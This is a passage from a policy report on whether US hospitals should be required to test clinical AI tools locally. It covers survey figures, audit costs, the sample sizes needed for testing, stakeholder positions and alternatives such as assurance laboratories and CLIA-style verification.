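"Most models" is also an imprecise measure of clinical testing, because the survey covers administrative tools too. In 2024, 67% of users had models for scheduling, such as predicting which patients will miss an appointment, and 61% had models for billing. These are easy to test because the hospital soon learns who turned up and who paid. A hospital could test its scheduling model, billing model and readmission score but not its sepsis alarm, and still correctly report that it had evaluated most of its models.

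Respondents may also overstate how much testing their hospitals do, since few executives want to report using medical software their hospital has never checked, even in a survey without penalties. The share of hospitals that run something like the silent trials described earlier is almost certainly below 71%, but no survey shows by how much.

### Newer surveys

The most recent national results, from the 2025 survey, cover use but not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The 69% doesn't show that use fell from the 71% Chang and colleagues reported for 2024, because the AHA changed its question to include tools outside the health record and the two teams treated "don't know" answers differently.

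The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeats the questions about testing predictive models and adds a matching set on generative AI. Nobody appears to have published the answers yet. The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire has the same questions and no new ones about method, sample size or results, so the next round of figures will have the same weaknesses.

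The lack of results matters most for generative tools, because hospitals have adopted them so quickly. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used AI to document visits, compared with 70% that used sepsis alarms and other tools that predict risks for inpatients. The answers on testing will need careful reading when they appear, because the questionnaire's example of accuracy for generative AI is the "usefulness of generated text", which is not the same as accuracy.

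Everson and colleagues found some signs that hospitals with little testing experience were among the first to adopt generative AI. In 2024, 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models already used a generative AI tool connected to the health record. After allowing for other differences, hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Perhaps they wanted to work out how to test it first, though a survey can't establish their reasons.

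A smaller survey from August 2026 did ask about testing before use. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS questioned 25 health system executives. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of them said their organisations evaluate other companies' AI tools before deploying them. But only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing them, so at least 12 organisations must be evaluating tools without one.

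Some hospitals run formal test cases with the vendor, and others compare the software's output with a person's work or try it in a limited pilot. A pilot can show whether staff like a tool and whether it crashes, but one that covers a single ward for a month may include only a handful of patients with the outcome the tool predicts. Some executives said testing is difficult when the AI is built into a vendor's platform or when they can't easily run it on their own data.

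The survey had only 25 respondents, so these percentages are rough, and the executives may not be typical. UPMC also has an interest in the subject because it has developed its own platform for testing AI models. The survey is better evidence of how loosely executives use the word "evaluate". The AHA's figures have the same problem, because the AHA counts all hospitals that report testing together, even though their methods vary just as widely.

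### Staff time and money

There are few published measurements of what a local test costs, and they cover different things. The most useful for staff time comes from Stanford, where Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) tested two models, Epic's and Stanford's own, that identify patients who may benefit from a conversation about end-of-life care. The work took 115 hours of staff time over 8 to 10 months.

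The audit covered both models in three settings (primary care, a cancer ward and general hospital medicine), with separate results by sex, race and ethnicity. Because it would have taken years to see which patients died, the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set period, and compared the models' predictions with the answers. The 115 hours are less than three weeks of full-time work, so most of the 8 to 10 months must have gone on waiting or other work. Clinicians most often said that poor demographic data and difficulty getting access to data would make such audits hard to do routinely.

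The Stanford audit would have cost about $11,500, assuming $100 an hour for salaries and overheads. This excludes the record system, data warehouse and expertise Stanford already had. A hospital without these would pay much more for the same audit.

Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), a team at Duke, give a far higher figure in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*. They put the cost of validating a kidney disease tool and integrating it into clinical work at $217,138. The tool identifies patients who should see a kidney specialist. The total overstates the cost of validation alone because it includes integration, which a hospital would have to pay for even if it skipped the test.

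The Duke figure is about 19 times the Stanford estimate, so neither is a reliable price for a typical local test. Both also predate current AI coding tools, which can probably shorten the programming. Even with those tools, a hospital running a silent trial may have to wait months to see which patients have the outcome.

Some costs arise only with the first test. Once analysts have written a program that finds sepsis cases in the records, they can reuse it to test the next version of the tool or a competing one. Other costs recur, because the hospital has to repeat at least part of the test after a major software update, maintain any test environment and pay analysts who could otherwise do other work. It may also need clinicians to read a fresh sample of records each time to confirm that the program still finds the right patients.

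If a hospital had four clinical tools and each needed 115 hours of testing a year, the total would be 460 hours, or about 22% of a full-time job. A large health system could easily spare the staff time. At a small hospital, the only person able to do the testing may also be responsible for the network, the printers and the health record system. Among the executives in the August survey, the leading barriers to adopting AI were limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialised staff.

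### Cost per patient

Most of the work in a local test is the same whether the hospital is large or small. Someone has to define the outcome, extract the data, run the analysis and present the results to a committee. A small hospital therefore spreads a similar cost over far fewer patients.

A test that costs $11,500 works out to about 29 cents per admission in the first year at a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year, and about $14 at one with 800. At Duke's cost of $217,138, the figures are about $5 and $271. If 2% of the patients at each hospital develop sepsis, the $11,500 test costs about $14 per sepsis case at the large hospital and $719 at the small one.

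The small hospital also gets less for its money, because its result will be less certain.

### How many patients a test needs

A test on a limited number of patients gives only an estimate of a tool's accuracy. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the uncertainty in an AUC. If *A* is the AUC, *n₁* the number of patients with the condition and *n₀* the number without it, the standard error is:

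SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n₁* − 1)(*Q₁* − *A*²) + (*n₀* − 1)(*Q₂* − *A*²)] / (*n₁* × *n₀*) }

*Q₁* is the probability that two random patients with the condition both score higher than one random patient without it. *Q₂* is the probability that one random patient with the condition scores higher than both of two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *Q₁* = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q₂* = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*).

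Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition, and finds an AUC of 0.75. Then *Q₁* is 0.600, *Q₂* is 0.643 and *A*² is 0.5625. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 0.71 and 78.67, which add up to 79.57. Dividing by 20 × 980 gives 0.00406, and the square root of that, 0.064, is the standard error. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.75, from about 0.63 to 0.87.

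That range is too wide to be very useful, because it includes both the 0.63 for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan and the 0.86 for the revised model at Tufts.

With 10,000 patients and 200 cases, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.79. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the additional cases. If the first hospital kept its 20 cases but added 99,000 patients without the condition, the interval would still run from about 0.63 to 0.87. A vendor's claim to have tested a tool on 100,000 patients therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many of them had the outcome.

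When clinicians have to read records by hand, a hospital can save work by including only a sample of the patients without the condition. With all 200 cases and a random 400 of the 9,800 other patients, the interval is again about 0.71 to 0.79. At ten minutes a record, reading 600 records takes 100 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The hospital first needs a quick and reliable way to find the cases, such as a search for certain test results. It also has to correct the positive predictive value for the patients it left out, since a third of the sample would have the condition, compared with 2% of all the patients.

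The precision of a test for bias depends on the number of cases in each group of patients, so a group with 20 of the 200 cases would have an interval about as wide as the first one.

### Published minimum sample sizes

Statisticians have proposed several minimum sizes for validation studies, also based on the number of cases rather than total patients. Vergouwe and colleagues (2005) recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016) also set the minimum at 100 cases but preferred 200 or more. Van Calster and colleagues (2016) recommended at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for studies that plot predicted against observed risk, because estimating a curve takes more data than estimating a single number.

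Riley and colleagues (2021) argue against using one sample size for every tool. They propose that the analyst decide how precise each measure has to be and calculate the sample size from that. For example, by Hanley and McNeil's formula, a hospital needs about 125 patients with the condition to estimate an AUC of 0.75 to within ±0.05. If 2% of its patients have the condition, it needs about 6,200 patients in total.

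The table applies these minimums to the two hypothetical hospitals, again with 2% of patients having the condition. For calibration, the fourth column shows how far the true ratio of actual to predicted cases could plausibly be from 1 if the tool predicted exactly as many cases as occurred during the test.

| Cases | Patients | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.75 | 95% interval for actual ÷ predicted cases | Time needed at 800 admissions a year | Time needed at 40,000 a year |
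|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.65 to 1.54 | 15 months | 9 days |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 1.32 | 3 years | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 6 years | 7 weeks |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 12½ years | 3 months |

The number of women with cancer was 23% higher than the ovarian tumour model predicted. A test with 20 or 50 cases could easily miss an error of that size.

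The small hospital can't realistically collect even 100 cases, the lowest published minimum, from new patients, because the vendor would probably replace the tool first. Past records help, but only as far back as the hospital has used the same record system and treated patients in much the same way. The minimums are easier to meet for common outcomes. If 15% of the small hospital's patients are readmitted within a month, it would see 120 readmissions a year and could test a readmission score in about ten months.

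A test too small to measure accuracy precisely can still catch a serious failure. In its first silent trial, the Toronto team expected an AUC of 0.90 and got 0.50. If a hospital got the same result with 20 cases among 1,000 patients, its confidence interval would be about 0.37 to 0.63, which rules out anything close to 0.90. Even without any cases, staff can spot some faults within a day, such as a tool that flags every patient or gives everyone the same score because a laboratory field is empty.

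## The case for and against compulsory local testing

A rule requiring every hospital to test its AI tools would apply to hospitals that now skip testing, but also to those too small to learn much from it. CMS could add such a rule to the Conditions of Participation, a state could make it a condition of hospital licences, or an accreditor could include it in its standards. Few organisations have openly asked for any of these. Most people who favour local testing urge hospitals to do it without saying whether the law should require it, although their reasons would also support a mandate.

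### The arguments for a mandate

The main argument for compulsory local testing is that a tool's accuracy varies from one hospital to another. In *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an expert interviewed tells health systems to "treat local validation as nonnegotiable" and cites Epic's first sepsis model as a cautionary example. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, similarly said in late 2024 that anyone who wants to know whether an AI tool works has to validate it in the situation where it is used, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*.

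Opponents can reply that some tools remain accurate at new hospitals. Duke's Sepsis Watch was highly accurate at all four sites of another health system, and a mandate would have made that system confirm this before using the tool. But the system knew this only because researchers had tested the tool there. The variation in performance between hospitals is a good reason for at least a cheap first check of every tool, but a weaker reason for a full silent trial each time.

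Hospitals have their own reasons to avoid tools that don't work, so the law may not need to require local testing. But those reasons are weaker than they look, because a hospital bears only part of the harm a bad tool causes. When an alarm fails to sound, the patient suffers, and the family is unlikely to find out that software was involved. The hospital may therefore get neither a complaint nor a lawsuit that would prompt it to check the tool.

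A second argument is that only the hospital has the necessary data. Unless the hospital shares its records, the developer can't see which patients developed sepsis or that the laboratory changed its equipment. A duty on developers alone would therefore fail whenever a hospital declined to cooperate. The best reply is that a hospital can give the developer access and let it run the test. That would save the hospital work, but the hospital would still have to agree to the test. Because the developer would be evaluating its own product, someone at the hospital would also have to check its definition of the outcome.

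Advocates can also point out that when testing is voluntary, independent hospitals do far less of it than hospitals in health systems. Opponents answer that independent hospitals lack analysts, and that a legal duty wouldn't provide them. This objection is strong for independent hospitals but weak for large systems, many of which have the staff to test and still leave tools unchecked. A mandate would probably change practice most at those large systems, which treat most patients.

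Patient groups have mostly asked for stronger oversight in general. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, warned the FDA that insufficient validation can create new safety risks and said that any flexibility meant to speed up AI should come with strong monitoring. In comments that MedTech Dive reported, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, said that a misfiring device means extra visits, extra tests and confusion for patients about why their care has changed. Hospitals rarely record these as harms from a tool, so a rule triggered by injury reports would miss most of them.

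Local testing is also more useful before a hospital buys a tool than after. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) tells hospital leaders to "govern before you deploy" and provides a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. A hospital that finds a problem before it signs can decline the tool or ask for a lower price. Once it has trained its staff and connected the software to its records, it has less power over the vendor and more reason to explain away a bad result.

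### Cost and delay

Opponents of new duties worry most about delay. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) says that poor regulation of AI devices can delay lifesaving devices and raise compliance costs where a tool's unpredictability endangers no one. Coleman wrote the paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours market-based health policy. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) told HHS that some manufacturers had abandoned promising tools because getting FDA authorisation was costly and complex.

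Those criticisms concern federal rules for makers, which delay a product once. A local testing mandate would delay it again at every hospital that bought it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how long the test takes. Suppose a hospital is considering ten tools, eight that would help patients and two that would harm them, and would use each for three years. If it ran a six-month silent trial of every tool, patients would lose a total of 48 months of benefit from the eight good ones. If the trials exposed the two bad ones, patients would avoid 72 months of harm. The trials would be worthwhile if a bad tool does at least two-thirds as much harm in a month as a good tool does good.

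A one-month test on past records would lose only eight months of benefit, so it would be worthwhile even if a bad tool did only a ninth as much harm as a good tool did good. The case for testing is weaker if staff would soon have noticed the bad tools anyway. Even so, delay is a much stronger argument against requiring a silent trial than against requiring a test on past records.

The Reason Foundation told HHS that hospitals may limit their use of decision support if it is unclear who must pay for validation and maintenance. This is a reason to settle who pays, and a mandate would do that, though some hospitals would dislike the result.

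A mandate could also affect which companies survive. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's rules for managing AI over its life raise barriers to entry and steer hospitals towards vendors that are ready for regulation. Local testing could do the same if every customer demanded the vendor's help, because a company with six employees can't support 50 hospital tests at once. However, in written testimony to a House committee, Ziad Obermeyer (2025), who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the FDA should focus on how well a tool predicts in representative data it hasn't seen before, and that this would simplify review and help smaller newcomers. Both arguments may be right, since a good public test would help a small company prove itself even if supporting 50 private tests could bankrupt it.

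### Small hospitals

A mandate could widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals. The American Hospital Association wrote in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to oversee and measure AI, and that many have therefore not deployed any. A testing requirement would give these hospitals another reason not to use it.

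That would be a loss in some places. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems, gives the example of software that spots signs of stroke on scans in emergency departments with few specialists. A large teaching hospital could manage without the software because it has a neurologist to call, but a small hospital might not.

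However, the hospitals with the least capacity to test AI tools may also have the greatest need to, because the tools may be most likely to fail there. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* cites a 2020 study in JAMA that found that most of the data used to train medical deep learning systems came from California, New York or Massachusetts, and that other states were missing completely.

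The most technical objection is that a small hospital has too few patients, so its results would be too noisy to act on. Suppose a rule required hospitals to reject any tool whose measured AUC fell below 0.75. By the formula given earlier, a hospital with 20 cases among 1,000 patients would wrongly reject a tool with a true AUC of 0.80 about 20% of the time and wrongly accept one with a true AUC of 0.70 about 22% of the time. A hospital with 200 cases among 10,000 patients would make either mistake less than 1% of the time.

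This is a convincing objection to a fixed pass mark, but a rule wouldn't need one. It could require a small hospital to check that the tool receives the right data and isn't failing badly, and to rely on other hospitals' results for the rest.

### Duplicated work

Stanford spent a combined 115 hours testing two models. If 1,000 hospitals each spent that long testing the same sepsis score, the total would be 115,000 hours, or about 55 years of full-time work. Much of that time would go to solving the same problems, such as how to find sepsis cases in the records.

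One team can write the outcome definition and the program, and other hospitals with the same record system can adapt them. Each hospital still needs its own result, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether the result differs locally. The objection therefore supports common methods more than it supports exempting hospitals.

### What hospitals, doctors and companies have asked for

The main groups have stated their positions in response to three federal inquiries. In late 2025, the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and received more than 100 comments. In December 2025, HHS asked how it could speed the adoption of AI in clinical care. That request drew nearly 500 replies by its deadline of February 23, 2026, according to JD Supra's *HHS Asks the Public*. The FDA's paper on generative devices then drew more than 500 comments by the autumn. HHS had said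 it wanted an "industry-supportive" approach, so it's unsurprising that the hospital and industry replies below don't ask for new duties on hospitals.

Of these groups, the Federation of American Hospitals most strongly supports testing before use. It asks HHS to adopt "rigorous multisite pre-deployment validation", standard reports of the results and continuous monitoring afterwards. It wants the evidence to come from public test sites, trials in ordinary care and independent laboratories, and it wants federal money for shared evaluation. It also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, write common standards for testing and validation.

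But the Federation doesn't ask for a test at every hospital. It wants hospitals to be free to assess their own risks and choose protections accordingly, and it wants accreditation to stay voluntary, with signals to buyers instead of "prescriptive regulatory requirements". It also asks for a single federal framework that would override state AI laws, which would stop states from imposing their own testing duties. It objects to treating hospitals as developers, even when they build tools for internal use. It says clinicians should remain the final "validators" of what AI tools produce, but checking each output doesn't replace testing the tool.

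In its December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association puts more of the work on vendors. It supports evaluating tools after launch but says vendors must be responsible for the integrity of what they sell. It asks the FDA to set vendor standards for performance measures, the results that should trigger further review, and what vendors must tell users. It also wants the FDA's system for reporting injuries and malfunctions to include problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between a tool's training data and its current patients.

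The association wants these standards to exclude decision-support tools that aren't legally devices. It argues that extra requirements could be impractical because hospitals and companies often build such tools for a particular problem and use them for perhaps six months. That is reasonable for a temporary tool, but the exemption would also cover a readmission score that a hospital uses for ten years and that may never have gone through FDA review.

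The association wanted more federal involvement in disclosure than it got. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) reports that its reply to HHS supported transparency standards in the certification of health record software. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents doctors' practices, warned in its reply that less disclosure could leave practices with more of the evaluation and liability. Few practices are ready for that, judging by the group's January 2026 poll of 328 practice leaders, in which 20% had AI governance structures or policies in place, 22% were developing them and 56% had none. ONC went ahead with the repeal in October.

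The hospital association sent the FDA further recommendations on October 19 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In the same round of recommendations, provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The AMA called for oversight based on risk. ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wanted manufacturers to be accountable, and it supported joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under relaxed rules (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

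Device makers have resisted extra duties too. The trade group AdvaMed told the FDA in the earlier round that existing quality rules provide for validation and monitoring, and that duplicating them could undermine safety. In its reply to HHS, AdvaMed (2026) said adoption depends on stable Medicare payment for AI. The Federation of American Hospitals makes the same complaint about payment. If neither hospitals nor device makers are paid for testing, each has a reason to say the other should do it.

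The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI companies, health systems and employers, warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It asks the FDA to scale requirements to risk and to test devices on specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of on general "competency". It also asks for examples of when a silent trial would give the agency enough reliable evidence of how well a device performs and fits into clinical work. The Chamber therefore accepts hospital testing as a way to get authorisation, but it doesn't propose that each buyer repeat the test.

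Developers are better placed to test in some respects, because they know how the tool works, can repair it and can spread the cost over many customers. The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, a group of heart specialists, shares the AMA's concern that doctors may be blamed for tools they had no part in designing, validating or choosing. But a developer can only test on the data it has. The sensible division is for developers to supply the method and fix the faults, while hospitals supply the data and decide whether the result is good enough. The Federation comes close to this when it asks developers to collaborate in monitoring, but none of these groups offers to accept a legal duty to do the hospital's part.

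### Middle courses

Several proposals would increase local testing without requiring every hospital to run a full trial of every tool. They differ in whom they would bind and who would pay. Some backers haven't addressed payment, so parts of the last column are inferences.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Duties scaled to risk | Developers, hospitals or both | Whoever has the duty |
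| Verification on the CLIA pattern | Hospitals that use the tools covered | Hospitals, probably including inspection fees |
| Assurance laboratories | No one, unless a law or buyers demanded a laboratory's report | Probably developers, through fees, with some public grants |
| Testing software from record vendors | No one | The vendor for the software, the hospital for staff time |
| Shared technical help | Only hospitals that accepted it, under the terms of the grant | Mostly federal or state government |
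| Gottlieb's framework | Academic medical centres that build their own models | Probably the centres |

### Duties scaled to risk

Nearly every group that commented supports rules "based on risk", but they disagree about who should have the duties. The hospital association uses the phrase to mean stricter standards for vendors, while the Federation uses it to mean freedom for hospitals to set their own. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, suggested that models that don't change by themselves might need no monitoring after sale. Epic's first sepsis model shows the weakness of that idea, because a model that stays the same can still be used on patients unlike those it was built on.

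Some hospitals already sort tools by risk. UChicago Medicine, for example, assigns every AI product a risk level before evaluating it (Dyrda 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). A law based on risk might require a silent trial for a sepsis alarm, a test on past records for a readmission score, and no test for software that predicts missed appointments. This would focus effort where mistakes do the most harm, and small hospitals that use few high-risk tools would avoid most of the work.

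Companies would then have a reason to get their products into a lower category. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries encourage manufacturers to design around them, and the Bipartisan Policy Center reports that some already do this to avoid FDA jurisdiction, for example by presenting a product as a general wellness tool. Regulators can also misjudge risk. If a seemingly harmless program that decides who gets a follow-up call passes over the sickest patients every day for three years, it may do more damage than an alarm that staff have learned to distrust.

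Testing duties could instead depend on a hospital's capacity. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. Tiers would make a rule easier to meet, but patients at small hospitals would get less protection from the same tool unless someone else did the rest of the testing.

### Verification on the CLIA pattern

The proposal closest to a mandate would extend the approach used for laboratories to clinical AI. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Jackson, Sendak and colleagues (2024) compare the quality requirements for laboratory tests with those that clinical AI needs, find that they overlap, and propose changes to adapt the laboratory model to AI. Two of the researchers, Sendak and Balu, worked on the Duke cost estimate described earlier, so they know how much a hospital may have to spend. *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About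 Safety* reports a similar argument from Gary Weissman and colleagues, who think the laboratory model could add some safety without holding back innovation.

Under such a rule, a hospital would name someone responsible for its predictive tools, check each one before its first use, keep the results and show them to inspectors. The hospital would decide how many patients to include in each check. The simplest tools could be exempt. Hospitals would bear the cost, and if the government copied CLIA fully, they would also pay fees to fund the inspections.

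A rule closely modelled on CLIA would check only whether the software calculates its output correctly, not whether its predictions are accurate. A rule that also covered predictions would again face the problem that small hospitals have too few cases. Inspectors would need training to tell whether an analysis is sound or just well presented, and without it they might check only that the paperwork exists. The quality of the programme would depend heavily on who wrote the detailed requirements.

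A full equivalent of CLIA would probably need an act of Congress. Congress passed CLIA in 1988 after newspapers reported that laboratories had misread cervical smears and that women had died of cancers the tests should have caught. No failure of clinical AI has yet had a similar effect on lawmakers, perhaps partly because the failures of untested tools are rarely noticed.

### Assurance laboratories

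An assurance laboratory would test AI tools for many hospitals. CHAI, the coalition that later wrote guidance with the Joint Commission, began planning a network of these laboratories under President Biden. Axios reported in late 2024 that they would validate tools on data representative of a region's patients, check the tools over time and present results in a standard form, like a nutrition label.

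The argument for them is that testing is hard for a single hospital. Califf said he didn't know of any American health system capable of the validation needed. The silent trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts show that he was too pessimistic about a first accuracy test, but his doubts were more reasonable about tracking dozens of tools for years. At Sanford Health, which then had 48 medical centres, a committee reviewed each new AI product and a data team validated it before use. David Newman, who runs Sanford's virtual care, told Axios that the work took enormous resources, still relied on outside studies and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

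CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted laboratories without "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose products they tested. This is hard to arrange because most organisations with enough patient data are large health systems, and some of these develop AI or have partnerships with companies that do. A laboratory has a reason to please a developer that pays for its tests, and a developer may fear an unfair result or the loss of its secrets if a rival health system runs the laboratory. CHAI's own members include Microsoft and Google, which led critics to say that established companies would end up judging their smaller competitors.

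The plan had some federal support at first. Senior officials from the FDA and ONC took part in CHAI's work and held nonvoting seats on its board, which they gave up in 2024. That year several House Republicans questioned whether the FDA meant to give part of its role to laboratories with conflicts of interest. In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary in the Trump administration, made clear that the department did not support the coalition.

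Without federal backing, a laboratory's report matters only as much as buyers decide it does. A hospital could refuse to consider any tool without one, but a small hospital acting alone has little power to insist. The federal government could give the reports more weight without making laboratory testing compulsory. The FDA already lets accredited outside organisations review some 510(k) applications, and it could similarly accept laboratory results as evidence. The Federation's February request for independent test laboratories suggests that hospitals still like the idea, even though CHAI has since put more effort into guidance and playbooks.

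### Why a central test can't replace a local one

A laboratory could produce much better evidence than most hospitals can, because it would have thousands of cases and experienced staff. But for a hospital whose patients were not in the test, the result is still external validation, however many patients the test covers.

Suppose a laboratory tests a tool on so many patients that its average AUC of 0.80 is almost certain. Suppose also that the tool's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, close to the spread among the four health systems that tested Epic's revised sepsis model. If the variation follows a bell curve, the AUC at any one hospital will usually be between about 0.70 and 0.90. Adding more patients to the laboratory's data won't narrow that range for a hospital that wasn't part of the test.

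A small local test can, when the hospital combines it with the central result. A common statistical method takes a weighted average of the two:

Estimate = *w* × local result + (1 − *w*) × central average, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between hospitals and SE is the standard error of the local result. With 20 cases among 1,000 patients, SE is about 0.06, so *w* is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0036), or about 0.41. If the hospital measures an AUC of 0.65, the combined estimate is 0.41 × 0.65 + 0.59 × 0.80, or about 0.74, with a range of roughly 0.66 to 0.81. The hospital learns that the tool probably performs worse there than average, even though its own test is too small to rely on alone. With 200 cases, *w* rises to about 0.87, so the combined estimate depends mostly on the local result.

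This calculation answers much of the objection that small hospitals get noisy results, because the decision doesn't depend on either test alone. It works only if the laboratory reports how much results varied between sites as well as the average. It also assumes that the hospital is similar enough to those in the laboratory's data to be treated as one of them, which may not be true of a remote rural hospital if all the data came from teaching hospitals.

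A central laboratory would miss some faults because it would test the software on data that its own staff had prepared. It couldn't detect that a hospital had linked the tool to the wrong field for lab results, saved its images in a different file format or set a threshold that produces more alerts than its nurses can answer. The hospital could find the first two faults quickly by running the tool on its live data.

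### Testing software from record vendors

Vendors of electronic health records could make local tests cheaper by supplying the software for them. In 2024, Epic released a free program called seismometer, which hospitals can use to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients, overall and by group. The code is public, so others can inspect and change it. A hospital enters the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes, and the program produces standard measures and charts. Analysts at each hospital don't have to write the same code, and the patient data can stay at the hospital.

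No law makes a hospital use a vendor's testing software, and a hospital that uses it still has to pay staff to prepare the data and interpret the results. The main danger is that the company that sells the predictive tool also influences how customers judge it. Public code makes a biased formula hard to hide, but most of the important choices are made before the formula is applied. In the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model, the two sides disagreed about how to identify sepsis and which predictions to count, not about how to compute an AUC. A hospital that accepts the vendor's default definitions may reproduce the vendor's favourable result on its own patients and mistake this for an independent check.

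A hospital can reduce this risk by having its own clinicians choose the outcome definition and read a sample of the records. Competition is a harder problem. If the software works most easily with the record vendor's own tools, compulsory testing would give hospitals another reason to buy from that vendor instead of a small company with a better product. Regulators could ask record vendors to let hospitals extract the predictions of any company's tool, and the matching outcomes, in a standard format.

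### Shared help for small hospitals

The American Hospital Association asks federal agencies to work together on training, technical assistance and possibly grants for hospitals that lack staff to evaluate AI. The Federation wants HHS to fund shared infrastructure and build tools that many hospitals can reuse. For example, one team of analysts might serve 20 rural hospitals, using the same outcome definitions and running the same test at each.

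After 2009, the federal government paid for about 60 regional centres that helped small practices and rural hospitals install electronic records. Money for a similar programme for AI testing may already exist, because Congress created a $50 billion rural health fund in 2025 and allowed states to spend some of it on technical help with technologies that include AI. Hospitals in health systems can share analysts and are more likely to test AI than other hospitals, which suggests that sharing works.

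Pooling also helps when each hospital has few cases. Ten hospitals with 20 cases each have 200 in total, enough to estimate an average and get some idea of the variation. The hospitals would need data-sharing agreements, or each could run the same program and share only its totals. But if the shared team defined the outcome wrongly, every hospital's results would have the same error.

The bigger weakness is that grants end, so a network funded for three years might test a hospital's first set of tools and then close before the vendor's next major update. The Paragon Health Institute similarly thinks monitoring after sale will not spread if it is too costly or burdensome for staff, so it wants any such monitoring limited to unpredictable devices that could seriously harm patients. Medicare could provide steadier money by paying for AI tools that meet a standard of evidence, as the Federation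 proposes, and could count a local test as part of that evidence. But hospitals that can't afford the first test would not qualify for the payment, so the poorest would still need help in advance.

### Gottlieb's framework for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb has proposed treating hospitals that build their own models differently. In early 2025, he objected to the FDA classing some tools as devices when they are built into health record software, which he argued could conflict with the purpose of the laws on digital health (Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*). According to RAPS, his 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum called for Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, because such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

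The proposal addresses the lack of an outside check on in-house models. This gap exists because, according to Weissman, most academic centres consider the systems they build exempt from FDA oversight. Academic centres are also best able to meet a testing duty, because they have the data, the analysts and enough patients. A framework for them could require a silent trial and a published result without raising the objections about small hospitals.

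Much would depend on how Congress settled details such as who inspects the academic centres and when an in-house model becomes a commercial product. A centre might develop a model under the lighter rules, share it with an affiliated community hospital and later license it to a company. If the lighter rules still applied once the model was shared, the community hospital could receive a tool tested only on the academic centre's patients. If they applied only within the centre, the community hospital would need a new test or an FDA-authorised version.

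Companies could fairly complain if an academic centre faced lighter rules than they did for an almost identical sepsis alarm. The centre could answer that it tests the model on the same patients it will treat and can correct the model itself, but that answer holds only if the law requires the test. Gottlieb's plan would also change nothing for most hospitals, because it covers centres that build their own tools, and most hospitals buy theirs or get them with their record software.

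## Checking tools after they go into use

Testing a tool before launch can't show how accurate it will be a year later. Its accuracy is harder to measure by then, because clinicians are acting on its output. After launch, the law mostly requires reports of deaths and serious injuries, which seldom reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

### How performance drifts

A tool's performance can drift even if nobody changes its code, for instance when a hospital opens a cancer ward or its laboratory switches to a more sensitive test.

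A model's calibration can drift slowly. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from Veterans Affairs hospital admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem.

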